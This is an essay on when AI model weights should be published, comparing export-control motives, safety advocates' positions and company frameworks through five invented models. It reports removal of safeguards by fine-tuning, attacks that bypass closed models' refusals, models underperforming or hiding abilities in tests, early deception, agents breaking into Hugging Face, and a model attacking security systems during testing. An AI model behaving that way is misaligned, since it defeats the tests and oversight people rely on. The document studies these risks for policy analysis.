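A government may want to withhold a model's weights because the model could help cause a catastrophe, or because foreigners would benefit from it. One hypothetical rule might withhold dangerous models, while another might withhold models that give the country a lead.

| Invented model | Safety rule | Advantage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Designs better computer chips but has no dangerous skills | Publish | Withhold |
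| Helps novices make a known virus but is otherwise mediocre | Withhold | Publish |
| Is the best in the world at hacking | Withhold | Withhold |

Both rules lead to the same decision about the hacking model, so the decision alone would not show which one the government had used. The safety rule would require monitoring if the company offered the model as a hosted service, and would also cover misuse by criminals at home. The advantage rule would be satisfied as long as the weights stayed in the country, even if foreign criminals could use the hosted service.

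The Chinese draft shows signs of both motives, safety and protecting a technological lead. The ministry gave safety reasons, saying that it wanted to keep AI under human control and warning that malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical systems, a danger that would spread if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it. But the draft also covers solar panel manufacturing, which those reasons don't explain, and the ministry promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That promise makes more sense for protecting a lead, because an old method of making malicious code can still do damage. Analysts in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) spoke openly of preventing the outflow of core technologies.

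The third motive for banning the export of models trained on core data is secrecy, since someone could extract state information even from a small, otherwise harmless model.

The EU's rules apply equally to European and foreign developers who offer models in the EU, so they come closer to being purely about safety than the American controls of January 2025. The stated reasons for those controls included weapons and cyberattacks, but the rule treated allies better than rivals.

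China's motive for controlling AI exports matters most for international agreements. China and the United States could both gain from a deal to keep virus-making models off the internet, as Amodei hopes, but they cannot both gain from a deal about which of them leads in AI. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. If China's controls are mainly about safety, officials could use those talks to compare thresholds. If they are mainly about advantage, the United States would have little to offer in return for tighter controls.

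National advantage can also be a reason to publish weights. Chinese companies trail the best American ones, and giving models away wins them users they might not otherwise get. If a Chinese company took the lead, national advantage could become a reason to keep its best model in China.

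## Never for near-AGI models: the position of safety advocates

Governments have mostly judged open weights by what models can do today, while people who fear that AI could cause a global catastrophe worry more about future models. In their own writings, almost none of these people say that the weights of a model close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, should never be published, though others often attribute that view to them. They usually oppose publishing such weights until certain conditions are met, and some well-known figures are closer to accepting publication once a model has been tested.

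### What the advocates have written

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, comes closest to "never". Balakrishnan and McIntyre, in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, report that he called for a ban on open-source models and said that open-sourcing big ones "is like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops. R&D World also describes him as strongly opposed to publishing weights. His comparison implies a permanent ban, since better defences would not make it acceptable for shops to sell nuclear weapons. But he was referring to "big" models, a looser category than AGI that could include many models that are already public.

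In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety head Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Meta AI head Alexandr Wang propose a narrower ban. They want an international agreement with a "definitive prohibition" on publishing the weights of any model as good at virology as an expert, and restrictions on open models with advanced hacking skills. These limits depend on particular skills, so they would block a mediocre model that excelled at virology but could allow a near-AGI model whose developer had somehow removed those skills.

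Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at policy institutes and universities, hold the clearest "not until" position. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, they expected that some highly capable models would soon be so risky that developers should not publish them, "at least not initially". The AI company Thinking Machines takes a similar view in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, arguing that a model held back today may become less risky as the world around it changes.

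The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has long warned about AI more capable than people, wants more than a rule about weights. Its *Summary* (2026) calls for a global halt to the development of the most advanced AI, open or closed. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. OpenAI's larger open model is above that limit, so the treaty would stop a company from training a new model on that scale, even for private use.

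| Position | Who | Which models they would withhold | What would lift the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Hinton | Big ones | Nothing, if the nuclear comparison holds |
| Never, for certain skills | Hendrycks and colleagues | Models as good as expert virologists | Perhaps a lasting advantage for defenders |
| Not until | Seger and colleagues | Some highly capable ones | A more resilient society and better safety mechanisms |
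| Not until | MIRI | Any new model above the training limit | Years of success in making AI pursue the aims people intend, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation |
| Only after testing | Özcan and colleagues | Advanced ones that nobody has shown to be safe | A convincing safety case |

MIRI's position may be closer to "never" than its wording suggests. If the halt could end only once the world had strong controls on proliferation, those controls might still bar developers from publishing weights.

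Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, does not belong with the "never" group, although people often mention him alongside Hinton. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he called open weights "not a black and white thing" and said his own group uses open models for safety research. He also co-wrote a paper that, according to FAR.AI's page *Yoshua Bengio*, identifies 16 technical challenges in managing the risks of open-weight models. This suggests he does not think withholding all weights is the only answer. But his essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* replies to people who think publishing the code and weights of AGI is the solution, so his support for openness has limits.

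Many others have no settled position. In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral", and that he knew of none that made opposing open weights central to its campaigning. Some had proposed policies that would rule out open models as a side effect. Safety researchers differ widely, and Greenblatt, for example, tentatively supported the release of gpt-oss while expecting it to cause deaths.

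### What counts as near-AGI

Advocates seldom use the phrase "near-AGI", and the descriptions they do use set very different limits.

| Source | Description | Do the best models of late 2026 fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Seger and colleagues, 2023 | Performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better | Yes, including open models |
| Bengio, 2024 | Human-level ability across a broad spectrum of cognitive skills | Arguably |
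| Greenblatt | Can fully automate human cognitive work | Not yet |
| Barnett, 2026 | Can cause a catastrophe or greatly help to build a system that can, as it stands or after modification | Barnett thought not in August |

The 2023 description, "highly capable", is the easiest to meet. Judging by their test results, open models such as gpt-oss and Kimi K3 already fit it. If the rule had been never to publish such models, developers would have broken it many times by now.

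But Seger and colleagues did not propose that rule. They thought some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, and that general ability was a reason to look for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. They quoted a warning from Anthropic that such help could arrive in "two to three years". In May 2025, about two years later, Anthropic judged that one of its closed models might carry that risk. Seger and colleagues also avoided the word "frontier" because the frontier moves, and a model slightly behind the leaders can still be dangerous.

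Bengio's description is his definition of AGI itself in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024). The best models now match or beat specialists at many written tasks, so whether they meet it depends on how broad the spectrum has to be and how much unevenness the definition allows.

Greenblatt's description in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* is much stricter. In April 2026, MIRI wrote that people seemed close to building AI better than human experts in every domain, which implies that they had not yet built it. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra that September covered hacking, not fully automating AI research.

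In the MIRI paper *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes of "catastrophically dangerous" models and avoids the concept of general intelligence. This is potentially the widest category, because it includes models that are harmless now but that somebody could turn into tools for building something worse. Barnett nevertheless wrote that existing models were not catastrophically dangerous. On a strict reading, the category might include open models that already help people write AI software, and the paper gives no test that would settle this.

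The virologist limit has the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in March 2025 that some AI systems without safeguards already beat experts on several virology benchmarks. By that measure, gpt-oss probably exceeded the limit on one test and fell short on two others, so a treaty would have to specify which test to use.

### The case for never, premise by premise

No single advocate sets out the argument for "never" in full, but all its steps have defenders:

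1. Nobody can take back published weights.
2. Safeguards do not survive publication.
3. A near-AGI model could let a small group cause a catastrophe, or could itself escape human control.
4. Defences would not be ready in time.
5. No test could give enough confidence that a particular model was safe.

Almost everybody accepts that publication is irreversible. The claim that safeguards can be removed or bypassed is nearly as well established for the methods developers use now. Seger and colleagues write that someone could remove the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. They also describe an attack in which researchers used the weights of two open models to create strings of characters that bypassed refusals in closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude. Publishing one model can therefore weaken the safeguards on others.

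"Never" depends on the stronger claim that no safeguard will ever survive publication. Even MIRI doesn't assume this. Its *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists two kinds of model worth developing, those that run only on specific hardware and those that nobody can fine-tune towards new dangerous abilities. If either protection worked reliably, the second premise would be false for the models that had it.

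The other premises also come in a weak and a strong form.

| Premise | Enough for "not yet" | Needed for "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible release | Nobody can recall the weights | The same |
| Safeguards | Today's do not survive | None ever will |
| Catastrophe | The model might make one possible | The same, and the risk always outweighs the benefits |
| Defences | They are not ready now | They will never be good enough |
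| Tests | Today's cannot clear this model | No future test could |

An example with invented figures shows why the strong forms matter. Suppose that publishing a model would bring 5 units of benefit, 1 of them in the first year, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous and would also do 100 units of harm. Suppose also that nobody else is about to publish anything similar.

| Policy | If a year of study shows whether it is dangerous | If a year of study shows nothing |
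|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5 | −5 |
| Study for a year, then publish unless the study finds danger | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 4 − 0.1 × 100 = −6 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |

Publishing the weights now is a mistake in both columns. Irreversibility and a small chance of disaster are enough to justify waiting, but "never" is the best policy only if people will learn nothing useful over time, or will learn only that such models are dangerous.

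### Two kinds of catastrophe

The third premise combines misuse by people with escape by the model. On misuse, Greenblatt guesses that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, far more than he guesses for gpt-oss. He worries most about later systems that might take over, and thinks open models can reduce that risk by helping safety research and making the public more aware of AI.

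Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one person could cause a loss of control by removing a capable model's safeguards and setting it loose. They cite ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone instructed to cause harm. It achieved nothing, but they think a much better model might copy itself between data centres and steal money to pay for them. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a forum post, argues that such risks are far harder to reduce in systems built on open models than inside a lab, and that nobody has a workable plan.

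However, a model can also escape from a closed lab, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that open weights add only a limited takeover risk, because closed models are about six months ahead and could help people prepare if their developers had made them safe. Much of the argument depends on that condition, and Alexander also thinks that nobody yet knows how to make them safe. The risk of escape is therefore as much a reason not to build near-AGI models as a reason not to publish them.

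### Whether any test could be enough

A test before publication measures what attackers can do with a model at that time, but the weights remain available for years. A reader's comment under *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* gives an example. Meta published its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. By February 2025, people could cheaply fine-tune it into a reasoning model with about 1,000 worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Testers in 2024 could not have tried this, because the technique came later.

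Models may also behave differently when tested. MIRI warns that they may deliberately underperform, and Yoshua Bengio told Transformer that some leading models had shown early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their situation.

These are good reasons to distrust a passed safety test, but they apply to closed models too, as Seger and colleagues acknowledge. If no test can show that a near-AGI model is safe enough to publish, it is unclear why one could show that it is safe enough to run as a hosted service. MIRI concludes that nobody should train such a model. Hinton does not, because he thinks economic incentives have made it unfeasible to slow AI down.

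Someone can consistently accept a company hosting a near-AGI model while opposing the release of its weights. The company can monitor a hosted model and switch it off, so it needs less confidence beforehand that the model is safe. But this difference is only a reason for a stricter test before releasing weights. Showing that no model could ever pass that test requires a further argument.

### Whether defenders gain more

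Supporters of open weights often point to open-source software, where publishing the code has usually helped people find and fix flaws. Seger and colleagues examine the comparison with the help of five questions from earlier research by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe:

- Would attackers or defenders have got the knowledge anyway?
- Can each side understand and apply it?
- How many people will work on defences?
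- Do good solutions exist?
- How hard is it to spread them?

Most of these factors favour openness in software. Attackers would often find the flaws anyway, and a patch usually fixes a flaw completely and reaches users automatically. With AI models, researchers may not know what caused a problem, fixes are often partial, and nobody can make people adopt the corrected version. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that publishing advanced AI favours attackers more than publishing software does.

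The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig rejected the software comparison more bluntly, calling it "an obviously fallacious argument" in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. He argued that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb. He was worried about future models rather than those of the time.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a browser such as Chrome may hold up well against attack because it gets frequent updates, but the software that runs power grids and water systems can go unpatched for years because operators cannot stop the machinery or the supplier has closed. They agree with Amodei that defence against biological viruses is slower than attack. Their general rule is to share a technology widely if it favours defence, and to restrict it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe.

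Scott Alexander makes the best case for waiting before restricting anything, in Astral Codex Ten. He points out that the median non-state attack in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, and that a small attack that kills a few people would prompt governments to act. He expects a wave of hacking to have the same effect. On this view, campaigners would waste their influence by fighting now.

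He acknowledges the main weakness, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that no small attack may happen in between. His plan also faces a problem the NTIA identified, that clear evidence may come only after a dangerous model is public. His argument works better for hacking, where most victims can recover, than for a virus. He does not apply it to a takeover by superintelligent AI, because he expects such a system to hide its intentions until it is ready.

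All of this supports "not yet" for some biological and hacking skills, but the evidence for "never" is thinner. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many viruses still have no cure, and that the United States failed to build a complete missile defence during the Cold War. These cases show that attack can keep its advantage for decades, but not that it will do so against defenders who also have near-AGI models.

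### Whether someone else will publish anyway

A company that vows never to publish the weights of a near-AGI model only delays public access if another company publishes an equivalent. Keeping such weights private forever is therefore realistic only under a rule that binds every developer capable of building such a model.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals could agree on a treaty against publishing weights. They doubt that great powers would stop developing dangerous abilities, because their armed forces want them. But a state can keep a weapon for itself and still want to deny it to terrorists. They cite the United States, which paid to secure nuclear and chemical material in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. On this view, a treaty against publishing is easier to reach than one against building. It would also be easy to check, since anyone can see a public upload, though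 by then it would be too late to prevent it.

MIRI thinks a rule about publishing comes too late. Barnett explains that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments can watch the small number of large data centres where developers train models, but once a dangerous model is public, they would also have to watch almost every small cluster. Barnett also thinks a state could never prove to its rivals that it had deleted a model, because a model fits in about a terabyte. MIRI's alternative needs far more cooperation than a ban on publishing, and MIRI admits in its draft treaty that the political will does not yet exist.

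### Concentration of power

The most serious objection to "never" is that if developers withhold every near-AGI model, a few companies or governments will control the most powerful technology in the world. It is serious partly because some advocates share the worry. Bengio lists the sharing of power as a benefit of open weights. Astral Codex Ten describes a choice between living as free yeomen and as corporate serfs, and Zuckerberg's August essay made a similar case.

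MIRI replies in its draft treaty that without a halt, one to ten people might end up in control of superintelligence, so stopping development is the best protection. This argument works for MIRI because it wants nobody to have such a model, but it does not help people who would let companies build near-AGI models and only forbid them to publish the weights. That rule would leave power with the companies, as critics fear.

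Advocates of that kind have to share control in some other way:

- Seger and colleagues suggest democratic oversight of development, and access for outside researchers and auditors.
- Hendrycks and colleagues would leave the most dangerous models with several responsible states, rather than with one state or with everyone. They also suggest giving each citizen a key to a share of computing power, to use or to rent out.
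- Bengio has called for international institutions, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, reports that he saw Mythos as proof of the urgency.

So far these are proposals, whereas anyone can download an open model today.

But open weights may spread power less than their supporters hope. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country's power will depend on how many chips it has as well as how good its models are. If everyone has the same model, the owner of 100,000 chips can run far more copies of it than the owner of one. Publishing weights does create competition among hosts, so no single company can cut a customer off from the model.

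The objection is especially strong for people under authoritarian governments. A government can block a foreign service or monitor its users, but this is harder with a model that someone runs in private. However, Webster doubts how useful the best Chinese open models are to dissidents, which weakens this point. The authorities can also download models, and Seger and colleagues list cheap automated surveillance among the likely misuses.

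MIRI concedes that governments could abuse parts of its proposed treaty, such as monitoring computing and tracking researchers, but thinks the risk of authoritarian rule is much greater without a treaty. That comparison rests on forecasts that nobody can check yet. The drawback of a narrower ban is easier to describe, because a dissident would keep the open models that already exist, but the government might have trained a far better one for itself.

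## The same five models judged by each position

The positions are easier to compare when applied to the same model, but they serve different purposes. Meta and OpenAI have rules for their own models. Anthropic's chief executive proposed mandatory tests for everyone's models, the signatories of the July 2026 letter were lobbying a government, and the NTIA was advising one. Kapoor and colleagues offered a method for measuring risk, and a few safety advocates want some models kept private for good. So "allowed" under a company's rule means that the company could publish the model, while under the NTIA's report it means that officials should not stop anyone from publishing it.

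### Five invented models

Suppose testers ask 100 novices to complete a practice task in biology and another 100 to break into a practice network. With only the tools of 2021, 10 in each group succeed. The testers then repeat the exercise with the best open model already public and with five new models, all after hostile fine-tuning.

| Model | Biology | Hacking | What is special about it |
|---|---|---|---|
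| Best public model | 45 | 30 | Anyone can already download it |
| A | 20 | 20 | Weaker than the public model at both tasks |
| B | 45 | 20 | As dangerous in biology as the public model |
| C | 60 | 20 | More dangerous in biology than anything public |
| D | 20 | 70 | Finds software flaws for attackers and defenders alike |
| E | 10 | 10 | Near-AGI, and nobody knows how it behaves unsupervised |

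All five models refuse dangerous requests, and no more than 12 novices succeed with any of them when it is offered as a hosted service. C is therefore safe on its developer's servers, but only because of refusals that fine-tuning removes. Meta and OpenAI publish no figure of this kind, so we assume both would call a model dangerous once 40 novices succeed with it.

E is close to AGI, which Bengio defines as human-level ability across a broad spectrum of cognitive skills. Oddly for such a capable model, it gives novices no measurable help. Its developer might have filtered the dangerous material out of its training data, or the model might have hidden its abilities from the testers.

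### The verdicts

The table covers only publication of the weights. "Not stated" means the position's wording does not settle the case, and "no limit set" means the risk counts but nobody has specified how much is too much.

| Position | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Allowed | Withhold, probably | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| OpenAI | Allowed | Withhold, unless it is better protected than the public model | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold, probably |
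| Anthropic | Allowed | Test first; pass mark not stated | Test first; pass mark not stated | Test first; pass mark not stated | Test first; effect of an unclear result not stated |
| July 2026 letter | Allowed | Allowed, probably | Not stated | Allowed, probably | Not stated |
| NTIA report | Allowed | Allowed, but unwise | No limit set | No limit set | Allowed while officials keep watch |
| Marginal risk scholars | Allowed | Allowed, probably | No limit set | No limit set | Outside the method |
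| Advocates of "never" | Allowed, unless it is very large | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold, though skill limits would miss it |

### Model A: weaker than what is public

All seven positions allow A's release, but for different reasons. Meta considers a model rated "moderate or lower" safe for broad deployment without specific safeguards, and its framework might not cover A at all. OpenAI's framework covers only models with a plausible chance of reaching one of its thresholds. Amodei would exempt less capable models from testing. The NTIA would allow A because it adds nothing to what people can already download.

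The agreement depends on A's score of 20 more than on its rank. If A scored 42 in biology, it would still be weaker than the public model, so the NTIA would still have no reason to restrict it, but Meta and OpenAI would treat it as dangerous. As public models improve, more new models will score above a fixed line while being weaker than a public model. Hinton objects to "big" open models, so going by his wording, he might also object to A if it were very large.

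### Model B: no worse than a public model

Meta's wording can support either verdict on B. In the uplift studies that Meta describes, the control group has existing AI models. Here that would include the public model, so B's measured uplift would be 45 − 45, or zero. Meta also considers whether a model performs well enough to remove "existing bottlenecks" for an attacker, and the public model may have removed them already.

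The case for withholding B is stronger. Meta's "high" level requires only that a model be a material factor in an attack, and B would be one if terrorists used it, even though another model would have served them equally well. Meta also rated Muse Spark as probably high, although public models had similar scores.

B is High under OpenAI's framework because the comparison is with the tools of 2021, and 45 is far above 10. The public model matters only at the next step, when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI says the group considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The clause on rivals might let OpenAI accept weaker safeguards than usual, but they would still have to be more protective than the rival's. Both models reach 45 after hostile fine-tuning, so on these facts B is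 no better protected. OpenAI could change the verdict by making B harder to retrain.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares gpt-oss with other open models, but only as an extra question about a model that had not reached High, so the release is not a precedent for B.

Amodei wrote in his post for Anthropic that testing should show whether open models pose an increased risk. The context suggests an increase over closed models, which would mean comparing B's 45 with 12. But Amodei gave no pass mark. If every country had adopted his rule in time, the public model would have had to pass the same test, and B would be very unlikely to fail if that model had passed. Models like B are therefore mostly a problem in the years before such a rule takes effect, or in countries that ignore it.

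The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* called for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Nothing in it counts against B unless somebody has used the public model to hurt people. In that case, a protection covering every model of that ability would fit the wording, and B might fail.

One of the NTIA's three baselines is the open models already in circulation, so officials would not restrict B. But B's developer could not cite the report as advice to release it, because the report warns about adding to equally unsafe systems.

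Kapoor and colleagues are usually associated with allowing the release of a model like B, but their baseline is a world without open models, and by that measure B adds 35 successes in 100 over the tools of 2021. They would probably still allow its release because withholding B would be futile while its equal is public, just as they thought it infeasible to stop open image models from spreading.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to prohibit publishing models that are as good at virology as an expert. They make no exception when an equally capable model is already public, so they would withhold B if it is that good.

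### Model C: safe until someone retrains it

Meta and OpenAI both clearly treat C as dangerous to publish. Meta assumes that attackers can retrain an open model, so C's refusals do not reduce its risk to moderate. OpenAI lists three claims about malicious users. A developer can make two of them while C is hosted, that it resists misuse and that monitors will catch attackers. The developer can make none of them once anyone can download C.

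OpenAI also warned people who run gpt-oss that they may need extra safeguards to replicate the protections of a hosted service. That advice is useful to a hospital or a bank, but attackers will ignore it, so a developer could not rely on such a warning to justify publishing C.

Amodei did not specify whether testers should judge an open model before or after fine-tuning. The choice decides the result for C, which scores 12 before and 60 after. He has said it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open models, which suggests he would want the higher score to count. If so, C would fail any plausible test as a download but pass as a hosted service.

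The letter's signatories came close to describing C when they conceded that developers lose control of published weights. But they were arguing against a ban on open weights in general, so someone could agree with the whole letter and still think C should stay private.

The NTIA would count C's risk, because 60 exceeds each of its baselines: 10 for older tools, 12 for the hosted version and 45 for the public model. Officials would then have to show that the added risks substantially outweigh the benefits, but the agency set no figure for that. Kapoor and colleagues, who also set no limit, would first check how safe the hosted version is. If a skilled jailbreaker could raise its figure from 12 to 50, publication would add 10 instead of 48.

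### Model D: useful to both sides

D's score of 70 makes it dangerous under Meta's and OpenAI's rules. Its usefulness to defenders does not change that rating, but it does affect who gets access. When a model reaches its hacking threshold, Meta promises to study how much the skill helps attackers and defenders, taking into account their motives, money and expertise. Meta will also consider giving defenders, such as major software providers, access that others do not have. If the study showed that defenders gained far more, Meta might conclude that D did not substantially contribute to an attack, and could then publish it. But its framework does not provide for this, and a model rated "high" still needs safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate.

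Astra is the closest real parallel. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a second test from 20 more recent serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which a defender with the same model could have found first. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

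At launch, OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders access later. It expected its safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it wanted. That interference is a drawback of hosting D and the main argument for publishing its weights.

The letter's signatories wrote that "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to those of attackers. They also thought that open models let many teams find and fix flaws. Their letter is the only text that argues for publishing a model like D. But access can mean an account on a hosted service, and attackers who have only the public model are at 30, not 70. OpenAI signed the letter and restricted Astra just over five weeks later, so it evidently did not think that defenders always need the weights.

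Amodei disputed the letter on this point and wanted tests to answer the question. In 2024 the NTIA called the added risk of hacking unclear, and Kapoor and colleagues ask how easily society can defend itself, so both would want more facts about D's targets. Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict open models with advanced hacking skills, so they would withhold D.

### Model E: nothing measured and little known

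E has no measured uplift for misuse, so only rules about loss of control can block its release, and Meta's rule probably does. Meta starts with simple checks, such as whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, and a near-AGI model would meet that one. Harder tests cover whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer, and whether it can recognise a test and adapt its behaviour without being caught. A model also meets the second of these if Meta "cannot rule out" the ability with reasonable confidence. Meta's definition of "critical" also mentions new catastrophic risks that current methods cannot adequately describe or limit.

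Meta's figures for behaviour are more lenient. As an illustration, it would accept a score of at least 40 per cent on an honesty test called MASK, and harmful behaviour in up to half of the Agentic Misalignment scenarios. But these figures only inform a broader judgement, and E's research ability would probably be enough for a rating of at least "high".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats the ability to act alone for long periods as a subject for research and sets no threshold for it. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against a misbehaving model only if the model is High or Critical in biology, hacking or AI self-improvement. E is far below High in biology and hacking. If it were also poor at AI research, the framework would not stop its release, however strangely it behaved.

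A near-AGI model is unlikely to be poor at AI research, though, so E would probably be rated at least High there. OpenAI would then have to argue that the model cannot cause harm by itself, because it lacks the ability, has reliable values, follows instructions, works under close oversight or cannot reach anything important. E has the ability, and nobody knows whether its values are reliable or whether it follows instructions. Once someone downloaded the weights, OpenAI would control neither the oversight nor what the model could reach.

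OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, has three tiers for loss of control. A model in the second tier works about as well as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. E meets the first criterion, but nobody can tell whether it meets the second. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. However, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, as it did for hacking with Astra in August 2026.

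OpenAI's later practice also suggests that it would withhold E. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. People who downloaded E could monitor it too, but many would not spend the extra computing power, even though OpenAI trained gpt-oss in a way meant to keep its written reasoning useful for monitoring.

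Amodei wanted models tested for alignment risks, so E would need a test, but he did not specify what should happen if the result were unclear. The letter's signatories did not discuss a model like E, but they worried that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, which is a reason to let outsiders examine it. The NTIA counted escape from human control among the dangers it studied, but it thought restrictions would need significant evidence of risk, so officials would monitor E without restricting it. Kapoor and colleagues measure deliberate misuse and set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over.

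Even the advocates of "never" disagree about E. Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that he would never publish it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear loss of control, but the limits they propose concern virology and hacking, and E has neither skill. MIRI would have halted E's training.

### Sorting the disagreements

A disagreement is verbal if the two sides would reach the same verdict once they agreed on the facts and on what their words meant. By that standard, some familiar disputes are partly verbal.

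| Dispute | Kind | Model that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| "No ban" or "test first" | Verbal about bans, perhaps real about compulsory tests | C |
| "Substantially contribute" or "High" | Mostly verbal | C and D |
| "Premature" or "not at this time" | Verbal until a dangerous model has done no harm yet | C |
| Which baseline to use | Real | B |
| Whether refusals count | Mostly verbal | C |
| Who gains from access | Partly real | D |
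| What to do when tests settle nothing | Real | E |

**"No ban" and "test first".** Amodei and the letter's signatories both oppose a ban on open weights as a category. The signatories also praised "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", so they do not object to testing itself. The letter leaves open whether the law should require a test and block models that fail. Amodei would block C's release if it failed, since the test would otherwise serve no purpose. Some signatories might agree, and others would call that a premature restriction.

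Meta's "substantially contribute" and OpenAI's "High" set much the same threshold. Both companies look for harms that are plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo, and OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's earlier framework partly informed its list. Both require working safeguards before release, and they reach the same verdicts on A, C and D. The second and third tiers for hacking in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeat the substance of High and Critical under different names.

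OpenAI and Meta may still draw the line in different places. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while its governance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Meta gives no figure for a catastrophe. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether one would consider a model at 38 on the invented scale dangerous and the other would consider it acceptable.

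OpenAI and Meta use "Critical" to mean different things. At OpenAI it means a higher level of ability, while at Meta it depends partly on whether safeguards can contain the risk in the planned kind of release. A hosted D with effective safeguards might be Critical at OpenAI, as Astra was, but only "high" at Meta. A reader who assumed the word meant the same thing at both companies would wrongly think that OpenAI had released something Meta would not.

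**"Premature" and "not at this time".** Both phrases reject restrictions for now but allow them at some unspecified later date. The NTIA also set out a procedure, with thresholds for officials to act on, while the letter's condition is demonstrated harm. If C helps 60 novices in a test, that is evidence of risk, but nobody has been hurt, so the NTIA's procedure could lead to a restriction while the letter's wording suggests waiting.

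The dispute over B is about which baseline should govern the decision, and no definition would settle it. B scores 35 points above the tools of 2021 and level with the best public model. The choice of baseline matters little for B alone, because withholding it protects almost nobody while an equally capable model is public. It matters more over a series of releases, because a moving baseline lets small increases accumulate. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for the rating and a partly moving one for the safeguards.

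**Whether refusals count.** The companies and the letter's signatories mostly agree on this, since neither group claims that C's refusals would protect anyone after a download. They disagree about the consequence, particularly whether a law may set one pass mark for hosted and open models when only the open version of C would fail.

**Who gains from access.** Amodei's example was a pandemic virus and the signatories' was cybersecurity, so both could be right about their own example. They also disagree about D itself, but that dispute is factual, and Meta's promised study could help narrow it. It is also unclear whether defenders need the weights or only early access, a distinction the signatories did not make.

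The two sides disagree most about E because they draw opposite conclusions from the same lack of evidence. Meta and OpenAI count it against a model when tests can't rule out a danger. The NTIA, and perhaps the letter's signatories, think officials need evidence of danger before they act.

More testing would help less than it might seem. Suppose people run E on a million long tasks a day, and it does something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000. That is 100 incidents a day. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent test runs is

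(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95 per cent confident that the incident rate is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without an incident. Even then, the result holds only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. OpenAI ran a test in which models could attack nearby security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognised it was being tested would produce the same result.

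This clash also comes partly from who is deciding. A company can hold itself to a strict standard without wanting the law to impose it on everyone, and OpenAI did roughly that in the summer of 2026. So a careful developer might withhold E even though the NTIA would let it publish. The two positions would conflict only if another developer wanted to publish E and officials had to decide whether to stop it.

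### What published comparisons add

Özcan and colleagues compared governments' and developers' approaches in July 2025 and found no commonly adopted standard for when to publish an advanced model. They warned that one company may freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. The table shows similar disagreement, with different verdicts on four of the five models.

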